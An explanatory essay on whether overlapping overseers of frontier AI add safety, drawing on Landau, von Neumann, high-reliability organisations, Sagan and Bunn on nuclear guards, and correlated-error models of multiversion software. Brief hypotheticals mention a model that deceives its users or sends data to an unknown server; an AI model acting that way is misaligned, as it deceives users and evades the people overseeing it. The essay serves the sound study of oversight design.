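# Redundancy and institutional overlap in the oversight of frontier AI

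## What is the argument for overlapping overseers?

Redundancy means having more than one way of doing a job, so that the job fails only when every one of them fails. Engineers add it on purpose. An airliner that can fly on one engine usually has two, three or four. But Norman Fuqua warns in his textbook on electronic reliability, excerpted on the website Farnam Street, that redundancy adds complexity, weight and power consumption and is no substitute for good initial design. In public administration, the word is closer to a criticism. Reformers who find two agencies doing similar work usually propose merging them or closing one, because taxpayers seem to be paying twice for the same thing.

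Such reformers can find plenty of overlap in the US government. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, by the legal scholar Michael Doran (2011), cites a count by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, of more than a hundred federal programmes for surface transport, 82 for teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. More than a dozen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety. Most of the scholars Doran surveys want less overlap. The economist Milton Friedman, for example, proposed replacing America's many welfare programmes with a single cash payment. The engineer's habit of adding backups sometimes conflicts with the reformer's habit of cutting duplication. Congress authorised two engines from different manufacturers for the F-35 fighter jet, and in 2011 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying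 for one of them.

An overseer of frontier AI is any body that checks the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or the conduct of the companies that build them. It may be a team inside the company, an outside evaluator, a regulator or a government institute. Some overseers test a model before release to learn whether it would help a user make a weapon or break into a computer network. Others read the developer's safety plan and check whether the staff followed it, or watch for trouble once the public has access. Inevitably, some of them look for the same dangers. Governments and companies must decide whether this overlap wastes scarce experts or provides a margin of safety. The argument that it provides a margin of safety goes back to a 1969 article by the American political scientist Martin Landau.

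### Landau and the damaged rudder

Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with an emergency landing that Landau sat through as a passenger. Soon after take-off the pilot announced a mechanical failure, but the plane landed safely. The pilot later told Landau that something had gone wrong with the rudder and that he had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought luck had little to do with it. He called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and credited that redundancy with the plane's adaptability as well as its reliability. On this telling, the pilot got enough of the rudder's work out of parts that had other main jobs, rather than switching to a spare rudder.

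Landau's own field, public administration, instead treated duplication and overlap as wasteful. Doran quotes him calling this view a "cardinal doctrine". Under it, each task belongs to one unit, and no unit is surplus. The blog post *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) quotes Landau's 1969 article, which describes the units of such an organisation as "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable".

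A series of units with no backups works only if every unit works, so small failure rates compound. In the post's example, a process of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds as a whole in only 36.6% of cases. An administrator who removes every duplicate must therefore make each remaining unit nearly perfect. Landau thought it more promising to accept that units would fail and to arrange them so that the whole system would still work.

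### What von Neumann proved

He took the proof that this is possible from the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early digital computer. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, printed in 1956), von Neumann asked how dependable a machine's final answer could be if every component misfired now and then.

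His simplest design feeds the same input to three identical machines and passes their outputs to a component that reports whatever the majority reports. Say that each machine is wrong with probability η, and that the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each machine errs 10% of the time, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. But the component that takes the vote is made of the same unreliable stuff as everything else. If it misfires with probability ε, the error of the whole arrangement is

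η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A large machine needs many such votes in succession, so von Neumann looked at what happens when the output of one vote becomes the input of the next. If ε is below one sixth, the error settles slightly above ε; components that misfire 8% of the time give a long-run error of about 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts towards 50% whatever the starting point, which makes the output worthless. Voting can therefore produce a reliable whole only if the parts are decent to begin with. A full construction along these lines needed components that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly triples the number of components with each further step of the calculation, and von Neumann called it impractical.

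His second design, which he named multiplexing, carries every message on a bundle of lines. The bundle counts as a "yes" if at least 93% of its lines fire and as a "no" if at most 7% do. He estimated that with components that misfire 0.5% of the time, the chance of a malfunction would be 2.7% for a bundle of 1,000 lines, 0.26% for 2,000 and 0.025% for 3,000. Landau was impressed by this pattern, in which each additional thousand lines divides the risk by about ten.

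Landau inferred that the costs of redundancy "may then be quite manageable". That inference holds for agencies, though not for the computers in von Neumann's own examples, because nobody expects agencies to be nearly as reliable. Von Neumann calculated that for a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run eight hours between errors, or some ten trillion operations, its builders would have to multiplex it 14,000 times over, which was out of the question with the technology of the day. A government would be very pleased to cut its failures from one in ten to one in a hundred, and two agencies are enough for that on the most favourable assumptions.

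### From components to agencies

Landau then extended the argument from machines to government. His candidates for useful redundancy included the defence departments, the separate intelligence-gathering services, the antipoverty programmes and the many transport agencies. A legislature might sensibly give two agencies the same problem, so that one could succeed if the other failed. With enough redundancy, he wrote, a system can "sustain severe local injuries and still function creditably". He offered this as a hypothesis and, as Doran notes, did not claim that redundancy always works. The question was still open in 2017, when *Redundancy in Disaster Response Systems*, an article on how emergency services should organise themselves, found that the existing literatures offered contradictory theories.

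Landau thought redundancy could help an organisation find its errors as well as provide backup. He was struck by living things, which in von Neumann's account can diagnose their errors as they occur and correct or block the faulty part. An organisation with a single unit for each task has trouble doing this, because it has nothing to compare the unit with. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US defence department, which was paying more than $400 million on average for a launch, by the post's figures. The department learned only when SpaceX built a competing rocket that a launch to low orbit could cost under $100 million. The economist William Niskanen made a similar argument about budgets. An agency with no rival can ask for too much, because it knows what its work costs and the legislature does not; a second agency in the same business would weaken that advantage. Doran also credits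 the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell with pointing out that redundancy can reduce groupthink and "capture", the process by which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. An evaluator that depends on an AI company for its access and income is clearly at risk of capture.

Landau read the American constitution the same way. The separation of powers gives Congress, the president and the courts different main jobs, but each can block some abuses by the others. Federalism adds a second set of governments alongside the national one. Landau thought this arrangement could be, in a phrase from his 1973 article on federalism, "more reliable than any of its parts", though anyone who prizes tidy lines of command will find it clumsy.

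Overlap has serious critics, though, whose case rests on accountability rather than cost. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, a study of agencies that must answer to several bodies at once, goes back to a dispute of the early 1940s in which Herman Finer held that democratic government depends on clear lines of command and control. If a dangerous model gets through, everyone knows whom to blame when one body alone oversees the developer, but when five do, each can blame the other four. Von Neumann's mathematics doesn't address this objection, because it deals with components such as vacuum tubes, which aren't accountable to anyone.

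Landau returned to the subject with Donald Chisholm in *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988), which called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration. They argued that a manager who runs a task with the fewest possible people and machines also removes whatever would have absorbed a mistake. They cite Chrysler, which installed an assembly line with no inventory of parts and soon afterwards suffered a strike that idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They accept that it is reasonable to ask an organisation to do the same work for less once there is evidence that it does the work.

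Landau and Chisholm also argued for using redundancy selectively. Engineers list the ways each component might fail, trace the consequences, and add spares where losing one part could bring down the whole system, which is why a Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems. Landau and Chisholm wanted organisations to do the same, and to bring in independent experts solely to find faults in their plans. An outside evaluator of an AI model has much the same job. The weak point of Landau and Chisholm's paper is its evidence, which consists largely of disasters, such as the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and does not show how many lean organisations ran for decades without one.

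Real governments seldom place their duplicates with such care. Doran traces much of the American overlap to congressional committees, whose jurisdictions overlap. Each committee has its own reasons to create programmes and enough procedural power to protect them from amendment. The resulting duplication arises "by accident rather than by design", and an accidental duplicate is as likely to cover a trivial function as a vital one. The number of bodies in a field is therefore poor evidence of how well the field is protected.

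### Kinds of redundancy, kinds of error

Redundancy can mean duplication or overlap, a distinction Allan Lerner drew in 1986 when he extended Landau's work. It applies easily to AI. Two overseers duplicate each other when they do the same task, as when two evaluators both test whether a new model would help an amateur to grow a dangerous virus. They overlap when their main tasks differ but they share some of the work. For example, a security team's main job might be to stop thieves from copying a model, while an outside evaluator's main job is to find out whether the model deceives its users. Either might notice if the model starts sending data to an unknown server.

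Landau's pilot relied on overlap. A spare rudder would have been duplication, and one of the same make might have had the same defect as the original. Parts with different main jobs have less in common, so a single defect is less likely to disable them all, but they do each other's work less well. The security team in the example might notice the strange traffic and mistake it for an ordinary software fault, because it has not trained its people to look for deception by a model.

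An overseer can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to flag a real danger, and a false alarm is a flag or a stop where there was no real danger. Jenna Bednar (2012) describes the corresponding errors in *Redundancy*, a chapter on what holds federations together. She notes that every safeguard is imperfect. One that acts too seldom leaves the federation open to opportunists, while one that punishes too often causes frustration with the whole system. An AI overseer could avoid every false alarm by approving all models, or every miss by rejecting them all.

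Having several overseers also requires a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Under the most cautious rule, any single overseer can stop a release. Other rules stop a release only if a majority, or all, of the overseers object. The rule doesn't have to be set by statute. If a company's board in practice ignores a warning unless a second body repeats it, the company requires two warnings, regardless of its written policy.

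Overseers are independent, in the narrow sense used here, if one overseer's failure to catch a problem does not make another more likely to miss it. Two institutes with separate staff, budgets and legal status are not independent in this sense if both run the same flawed test.

### The arithmetic and what it takes for granted

If *n* independent overseers each miss a given danger with probability *p*, the chance that they all miss it is *p*ⁿ. Two such overseers that each miss 10% of dangers would both miss 1%.

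| Each overseer misses | One overseer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

In his 1973 article, Landau started with a more reliable unit, one that fails once in 100 times. Two such units would fail together once in 10,000 times, three once in a million and four once in a hundred million.

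In the bottom row of the table, four overseers that each miss half of all dangers together miss only 6.25%, which is better than a single overseer that misses 10%. This makes Landau's idea attractive for a young field in which nobody yet knows how to build one excellent overseer. But the result should also arouse suspicion, because four overseers that tossed coins would achieve the same miss rate while stopping about 94% of harmless models, which the formula doesn't account for.

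Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the overseers fail independently. Von Neumann remarked that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he chose the simpler assumption. He also noticed that a machine in a network with feedback may in effect store its mistakes and perpetuate them. Two legal scholars, Nancy Staudt and David Weisbach, gave the same warning about independence when they applied Landau's argument to poverty relief. Food stamps and a tax credit for low earners back each other up only to the extent that the agencies running them fail independently.

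A second overseer can help even if it is not fully independent of the first, as Landau's student Jonathan Bendor argued. If two overseers each miss 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If they always miss the same dangers, together they miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. Overseers that tend to make the same mistakes fall somewhere in between, so the benefit of a second depends heavily on how much their errors overlap. Correlation cannot by itself make the pair miss more than either would alone.

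The formula also applies only when one warning is enough to stop a release. Suppose three independent overseers each miss 10% of dangers. If any one of them can stop a release, a danger gets past all three 0.1% of the time. If stopping a release takes a majority, the figure is 2.8%, as with von Neumann's three machines. If all three must agree to stop it, the figure is 27.1%, nearly three times the rate for a single overseer. A government could thus add two competent overseers to an existing one and end up with less protection because it required consensus. The reason to require more than one warning is that when any overseer can stop a release, any overseer's false alarm can stop one too.

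Someone must also act on the warning. Von Neumann observed that in his simpler networks, where a single final component delivers the output, the reliability of the whole "cannot be better than the reliability of this last neuron". He avoided this limit by using bundles of lines with no single final component. Oversight of a company, however, usually depends on a chief executive, a board or a minister who receives the reports and makes the final decision. If that decision-maker wrongly dismisses one sound warning in twenty, at least 5% of dangers will get through, however many overseers there are.

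Finally, each overseer's miss rate, *p*, has to stay the same as the number of overseers, *n*, grows. That is a reasonable assumption for vacuum tubes, but people may try less hard when others are doing the same job. Michael Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work had taken the behaviour of agencies as given, although each agency can choose how hard to try and may count on the others to do the work. Even a partial drop in effort could undo the gain. If two independent overseers each let their miss rate rise from 10% to about 32%, together they do only as well as one overseer with a miss rate of 10%, and if their miss rates rise further, they do worse.

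## Do organisations that rarely fail owe it to redundancy?

Landau supported his argument with mathematics and analogies but few close observations of real organisations. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to make such observations. They studied flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations because they run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. The Berkeley group found a great deal of redundancy in them, but it is harder to tell how much that redundancy contributed to their safety.

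### What the Berkeley group observed

An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, where a small slip can kill people. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found crew members checking one another at almost every step. Before a plane lands, for example, the crew adjusts the arresting gear, which catches the plane, to suit its weight. They repeat the settings in two separate places, while others listen on several channels for anything that sounds wrong. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so if they see a danger. Rochlin and colleagues had expected such a hierarchical ship to run strictly by the rules, and the crew's flexibility surprised them.

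*Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's chapter looking back on the project, describes a "buddy system" on the carriers, in which a second crew member watches what the first does. The ships had twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to sound-powered telephones, so a message that failed on one could still arrive by another. In air traffic control, supervisors kept a constant second watch when traffic was heavy.

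These organisations had other habits in common. In an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Managers left routine decisions to the people closest to the work and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Everyone trained continuously. Roberts writes that redundancy alone did not keep these organisations reliable, and she gives much of the credit to a culture in which people stay alert to what they may be missing.

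A second check is of little use without that culture. In 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese ship and sank it. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required it. The redundancy that the navy had provided on paper failed because they did not speak up.

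### The trouble with studying success

The Berkeley group chose its cases for their good records, and Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still selects cases this way. To learn whether redundancy prevents accidents, a researcher would also need to study organisations that failed despite having plenty of it and others that rarely failed with little. Without those comparisons, the researcher can't tell whether a practice found in three safe organisations caused their safety, is a luxury that well-funded organisations can afford, or is simply left over from earlier practice.

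Roberts tells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about a practice that had outlived its purpose. On the eve of the Second World War, an officer inspecting an American artillery crew noticed that one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war recognised the stance as the drill for holding the horses. Anyone who copied the practices of an excellent gun crew would have copied that one too.

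The group also studied only parts of organisations, over a short period. Flight operations, for example, are one job among many on a ship that houses and feeds six thousand people. Air traffic control had been improving for half a century before the researchers arrived, so they could not observe how the accident rate changed as each check was introduced. More recently, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a study of air traffic control, found a gap between the theory and the practice in one of the settings that inspired it. The fieldwork shows that very safe organisations can have a lot of redundancy, and perhaps that they need it, but not how many more accidents they would have had without it.

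### Accidents that backups make possible

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful about hazardous technology. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local fault became a crisis because the operators misunderstood what the reactor was doing. Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in the long run. One is complexity, which allows parts to interact in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. The Berkeley group acknowledged the danger but thought good organisation could control it.

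If Perrow is right, redundancy can be part of the problem, because every backup adds parts that may interact. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells an example from the political scientist Scott Sagan. During the Cold War, the United States relied on a radar base at Thule, in Greenland, for warning of Soviet missiles. If the base went silent, commanders could not tell an attack from a broken communications link, so they kept a B-52 bomber in the air nearby to check. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost both the base and its backup, and might have concluded that a nuclear war had begun.

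In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) examines how aviation regulators use redundancy. They require that a safety-critical part fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Nobody can test a part for that long, so manufacturers install backups and multiply the failure probabilities, as Landau did. Downer agrees that backups make aircraft safer, but he distrusts the calculation.

Backups need something to manage them. When an engine fails, a device or a pilot must notice, cut the fuel and correct for the uneven thrust. Designers cannot give every manager a backup, because the backup would need a manager as well. Two engines can therefore still depend on the same pilots' judgement. When one engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 failed near Kegworth, England, in 1989, the crew shut down the working one instead.

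Maintenance can also make engines fail together. The same mechanics refitted the oil lines on all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 and left out the seals each time, and several engines failed in flight. To fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans, an airline must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, which takes little extra effort and makes engine failures somewhat more independent.

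Failures can also spread from one part to another. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. The industry had considered the loss of all three impossible. Parts also do not always fail in the way their designers expect. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth suddenly pitched upwards because of a faulty accelerometer. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a broken one would put out no voltage. This one put out a high voltage, which the computer did not handle correctly.

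### An aircraft with too many engines

Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show how a backup can do more harm than good. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Each engine therefore has a 1% chance of exploding and a 9% chance of failing quietly. With *n* engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

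1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ.

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine explodes, and the last is the chance that every engine fails quietly.

| Engines | At least one explodes | All fail quietly | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

Adding a second engine makes the plane much safer. After that, each new engine adds more danger than it removes, because so little risk of a quiet total failure is left. But the answer depends on how often a failure is an explosion. If one failure in a hundred were an explosion, instead of one in ten, the chance of disaster would fall from 1.2% with two engines to 0.4% with four. Boeing made a similar calculation for its 777, which has far more reliable engines, and concluded that two were safer than more.

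### Sagan on nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and described three ways this might happen.

First, extra guards can introduce a common-mode failure, a single cause that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Each new guard might be an insider working for the attackers, who may be able to let them past all the other guards. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Sagan also used an engine example, which Farnam Street reprints, and assumed that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. At that rate, Downer's aircraft would have an 11.5% chance of disaster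 with three engines, compared with 10% with one.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, the loss of effort that Ting had described in agencies. Sagan thought safety engineers had overlooked it because the components they work with are unaware of each other. The design writer Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have done better, but we can't tell from this case, because the reviewers may have been diligent and all relied on the same wrong information.

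The third is overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks. Sagan cites research finding that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles lying around. His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold weather might affect the seals. Four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle was lost.

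Other accounts of that night put the blame elsewhere. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. But Sagan's reading explains why the managers reversed themselves when they did. Downer found similar confidence among airlines, which had taught pilots of four-engined aircraft to treat signs that all four engines had failed as an instrument fault. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, and the crew restarted them after gliding out of the cloud.

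### Bunn's reply

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) agreed that guards are not like spare parts and added to Sagan's list. A site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards, skimp on background checks and training, or hold down pay, and interviews suggested that some American plants had done all of these since 2001. But Bunn pointed out that Sagan had shown only that guard numbers need careful thought. Whether more guards help or hurt depends on how strong these effects are, and nobody had measured them.

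Bunn showed how much this matters by changing one assumption in Sagan's model of shirking. In that model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard lowers it by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming that the guards succeed or fail independently.

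| Guards | Minus 15 points each (Sagan) | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn found that hard to believe, since many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't consider them useless. Under the milder assumptions, a few more guards help, but any beyond that are mostly a waste of money.

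More guards might even make each guard better. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also assign two people to every sensitive task, so no insider is ever alone with it. A single traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

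Bunn also objected to measuring effectiveness as a percentage without specifying the threat the guards face. A force that easily beats three attackers may lose to ten, so extra guards who add almost nothing against a small attack may be essential against a large one. He recommended testing the effect of extra guards by experiment. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with equipment resembling laser tag, and could use these exercises to compare forces of different sizes.

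### A simulation of the three mechanisms

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's argument with a computer model. The model starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. Managers hire until they believe security has reached its target, and they notice changes only after some months. If nothing else happens, hiring closes the gap.

When the model included insiders, security rose at first as the guard force grew, and then fell. Managers in the model can properly supervise ten guards, and infiltration becomes more likely as the force grows beyond that number. The managers responded to the fall in security by hiring still more people, which made it worse. Shirking alone did not have this effect, but it wasted money and worsened the insider problem by creating a need for more guards. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported these two mechanisms. Overcompensation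 alone did not make security fall below its target, because the simulated managers cut back their risky work when they saw trouble. Those cutbacks even softened the damage in a run that combined overcompensation with infiltration. But Ghaffarzadegan warned that overcompensation still brings a site to a critical point, at which infiltration can easily upset its security.

The model's result for shirking follows largely from its assumption that guards never drop below 55% effectiveness. They drop to 70% when the force is a fifth larger than necessary, so twelve guards are weaker than ten attentive ones, and it takes about seventeen to do the work of those ten. But with a floor of 55%, hiring enough guards always succeeds. In Sagan's version effort can fall to zero, and then hiring cannot succeed. The model therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Sagan and Bunn, which is about how real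 guards behave. Its finding about supervision is more useful. When managers expanded their capacity to supervise along with the force, security reached its target even with all three mechanisms at work.

### From guards to reviewers of AI models

Shirking and overcompensation arise because people know about the other safeguards. Both could easily occur in AI oversight, where evaluators can read each other's reports and executives know how many reviews a model has passed. The *Challenger* launch is a worrying precedent for release decisions. The engineers had incomplete data, the managers had a launch to approve, and a second safeguard made doubts about the first seem tolerable. An AI company might likewise release a riskier model, or release it sooner, because several bodies had examined it. Experiments can test how much people reduce their effort when they share a duty.

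One overseer's failure can spread to others. An overseer that misses a danger will usually issue a clean report rather than no report, much as the accelerometer on the Boeing 777 put out a strong signal when it broke, and other overseers may then relax or skip the same test. Each overseer with a copy of the model also gives thieves one more place to steal it from. These problems are the counterparts of Downer's explosions, and they limit how many overseers are worth having. Calculating that limit with his formula would require an estimate of how often these problems occur.

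George Apostolakis, who also replied to Sagan, doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, since a single guard may be unable to do the whole job. The same doubt applies to specialised overseers. A team that tests whether a model can help make biological weapons is not a backup for a team that tests whether it deceives its users. Adding the second team covers a danger the first does not test for, which may be worth more than a backup, but it would be a mistake to multiply the two teams' miss rates, because they are looking for different dangers.

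The Berkeley findings are harder to transfer to frontier AI. A carrier's crew lands aircraft repeatedly and sees immediately when something goes wrong, whereas an evaluator may not learn for months, or ever, that it missed a dangerous ability. Downer notes that regulators' confidence in a new airliner comes much more from long experience with similar aircraft than from reliability calculations. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so a mistaken assumption about redundancy could go uncorrected for longer. The crew also serves under one command, while a developer and its outside evaluators are separate organisations with different interests. Roberts says that researchers have paid too little attention to how linked organisations contribute to each other's failures. An evaluator who can only write a report also has far less power than the most junior sailor on the flight deck.

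Bunn's mock attacks would carry over well to AI oversight. Researchers could hide a known flaw in a model, vary the number of overseers who examine the model, and count how often someone finds the flaw. Bunn wanted people from outside the guard force to design such exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they rely on one another too much. Overseers of AI may be just as reluctant to consider that idea.

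## What does a second overseer add if both make the same mistakes?

In 1996, on the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Downer recounts that the backup computer, because it was identical, reached the same result and shut down milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up with four satellites on board.

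An obvious remedy is to have different people design the backup. In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. This resembles a government asking several overseers to examine an AI model separately. Engineers have used mathematics and experiments to study how well N-version programming works.

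### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by separate teams that never communicate can still fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Flight-control software, for example, has a simple job in level flight and a difficult one when the aircraft lands in violent, shifting winds. A mistake in one team's landing code suggests that the problem is difficult, so the other team probably made a mistake there too.

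The same argument applies to overseers. Let θ be the probability that an overseer of a certain kind misses the danger in a particular model. It is low for models whose danger is easy to spot and high for the others. The overseer's overall miss rate is the average of θ across all dangerous models, written E[θ]. Two such overseers who work separately both miss a particular model with probability θ², so across all dangerous models they both miss with probability E[θ²]. By the definition of variance, which measures how much θ differs from one model to another, this equals

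P(both miss) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of Landau's multiplication. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every dangerous model is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

An invented example shows how large the second term can be. Suppose 90% of dangerous models are easy to catch, and each overseer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard to catch, and each overseer misses 82% of those, so each misses 10% of dangerous models overall. The table shows how often all the overseers miss the same dangerous model.

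| Overseers | If independent | If they find the same models hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.5% |

Once the first overseer has missed a danger, the chance that the second will miss it too rises from 10% to 68%. The second overseer therefore removes about a third of the misses, whereas an independent one would remove nine tenths. Two independent overseers would miss 1% of dangers, and getting below that rate would take twelve overseers of this kind. Nearly all the misses that remain after the second overseer involve hard models.

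These figures assume that any one overseer can stop a release. If stopping it takes a majority, three overseers miss 9.3%, which is hardly better than one, and five miss 9.6%. The figure rises towards 10% as more overseers join, because most of them miss the hard models and a larger vote makes that result more certain. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, where the system in one of their examples worked best with seven programs and got worse when more were added.

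Even a small variation in difficulty between inputs can matter when the target is strict. In another of their examples, every programmer handled 99% of inputs correctly, and no more than a tenth of the programmers failed on any one input. If their failures had been independent, five programs voting together would have failed less than once in a billion runs. Because the inputs varied in difficulty, it took seventeen programs to reach that failure rate.

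### A second overseer with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered programs written by different methods, which might have different weak points. If A and B are two kinds of overseer, with miss probabilities θ_A and θ_B for a given model, the chance that one of each kind both miss is

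P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the models that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. If they tend to be easy for B instead, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent overseers would.

In the invented example, suppose the second overseer also finds a tenth of dangerous models hard to detect, but not necessarily the same tenth. Each overseer still misses 10% of dangerous models on its own.

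| Share of A's hard models that are also hard for B | Both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 6.8% |
| Half | 3.6% |
| One tenth (what chance would give) | 1.0% |
| None | 0.4% |

Ten overseers with the same weakness would together miss 1.4%, far more than two with entirely different weaknesses. A government that can afford one more overseer should care more about how the new one works than about how many it already has.

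Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended this result to hardware and drew practical advice from it. If there is no known reason to favour A or B, and two As would be as reliable as two Bs, the best choice is one of each. This is because the square of θ_A − θ_B cannot be negative, so the average of θ_A × θ_B cannot exceed the midpoint between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². With five places to fill and three types available, two As, two Bs and a C are better than three As, a B and a C.

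The advice changes if one type of overseer is clearly better. Adding an overseer that misses 80% of dangers would lower the pair's miss rate only to 8%, even if its misses were independent of the first overseer's. Adding one just like the first would lower it to 6.8%. Littlewood also warned that doing better than independence may be very rare in practice. Partial differences are a more realistic goal and seem worth having, since halving the overlap between the two overseers' hard cases nearly halves the misses in the table.

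Downer points out that designers with similar professional training, given the same problem in the same terms, are likely to arrive at similar designs. Two designs also can't differ in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter, and that is not obvious. Engineers sometimes go further and give each system different inputs. An aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and US Navy navigators compare satellite positions with bearings on landmarks. In AI oversight, one body might test how a model behaves while another reads the company's training records. Downer warns that even different inputs may be related. A company that keeps careless records may also give the testers the wrong version of the model.

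### How many overseers is a group worth?

Statisticians have a convenient way to express how much correlated opinions are worth. Suppose that *k* overseers each vote on whether a model is dangerous, and that the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one overseer's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of the error by *k*. With correlated votes the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. The group therefore gives as much information as a smaller number of independent overseers, its effective number:

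effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between overseers' misses, ρ, is 0.3, ten overseers are worth about 2.7 independent ones. Adding more raises the effective number toward a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 in this case. In the invented example, where overseers find the same models hard, ρ is 0.64. Two overseers are then worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more always leaves the total below 1.6.

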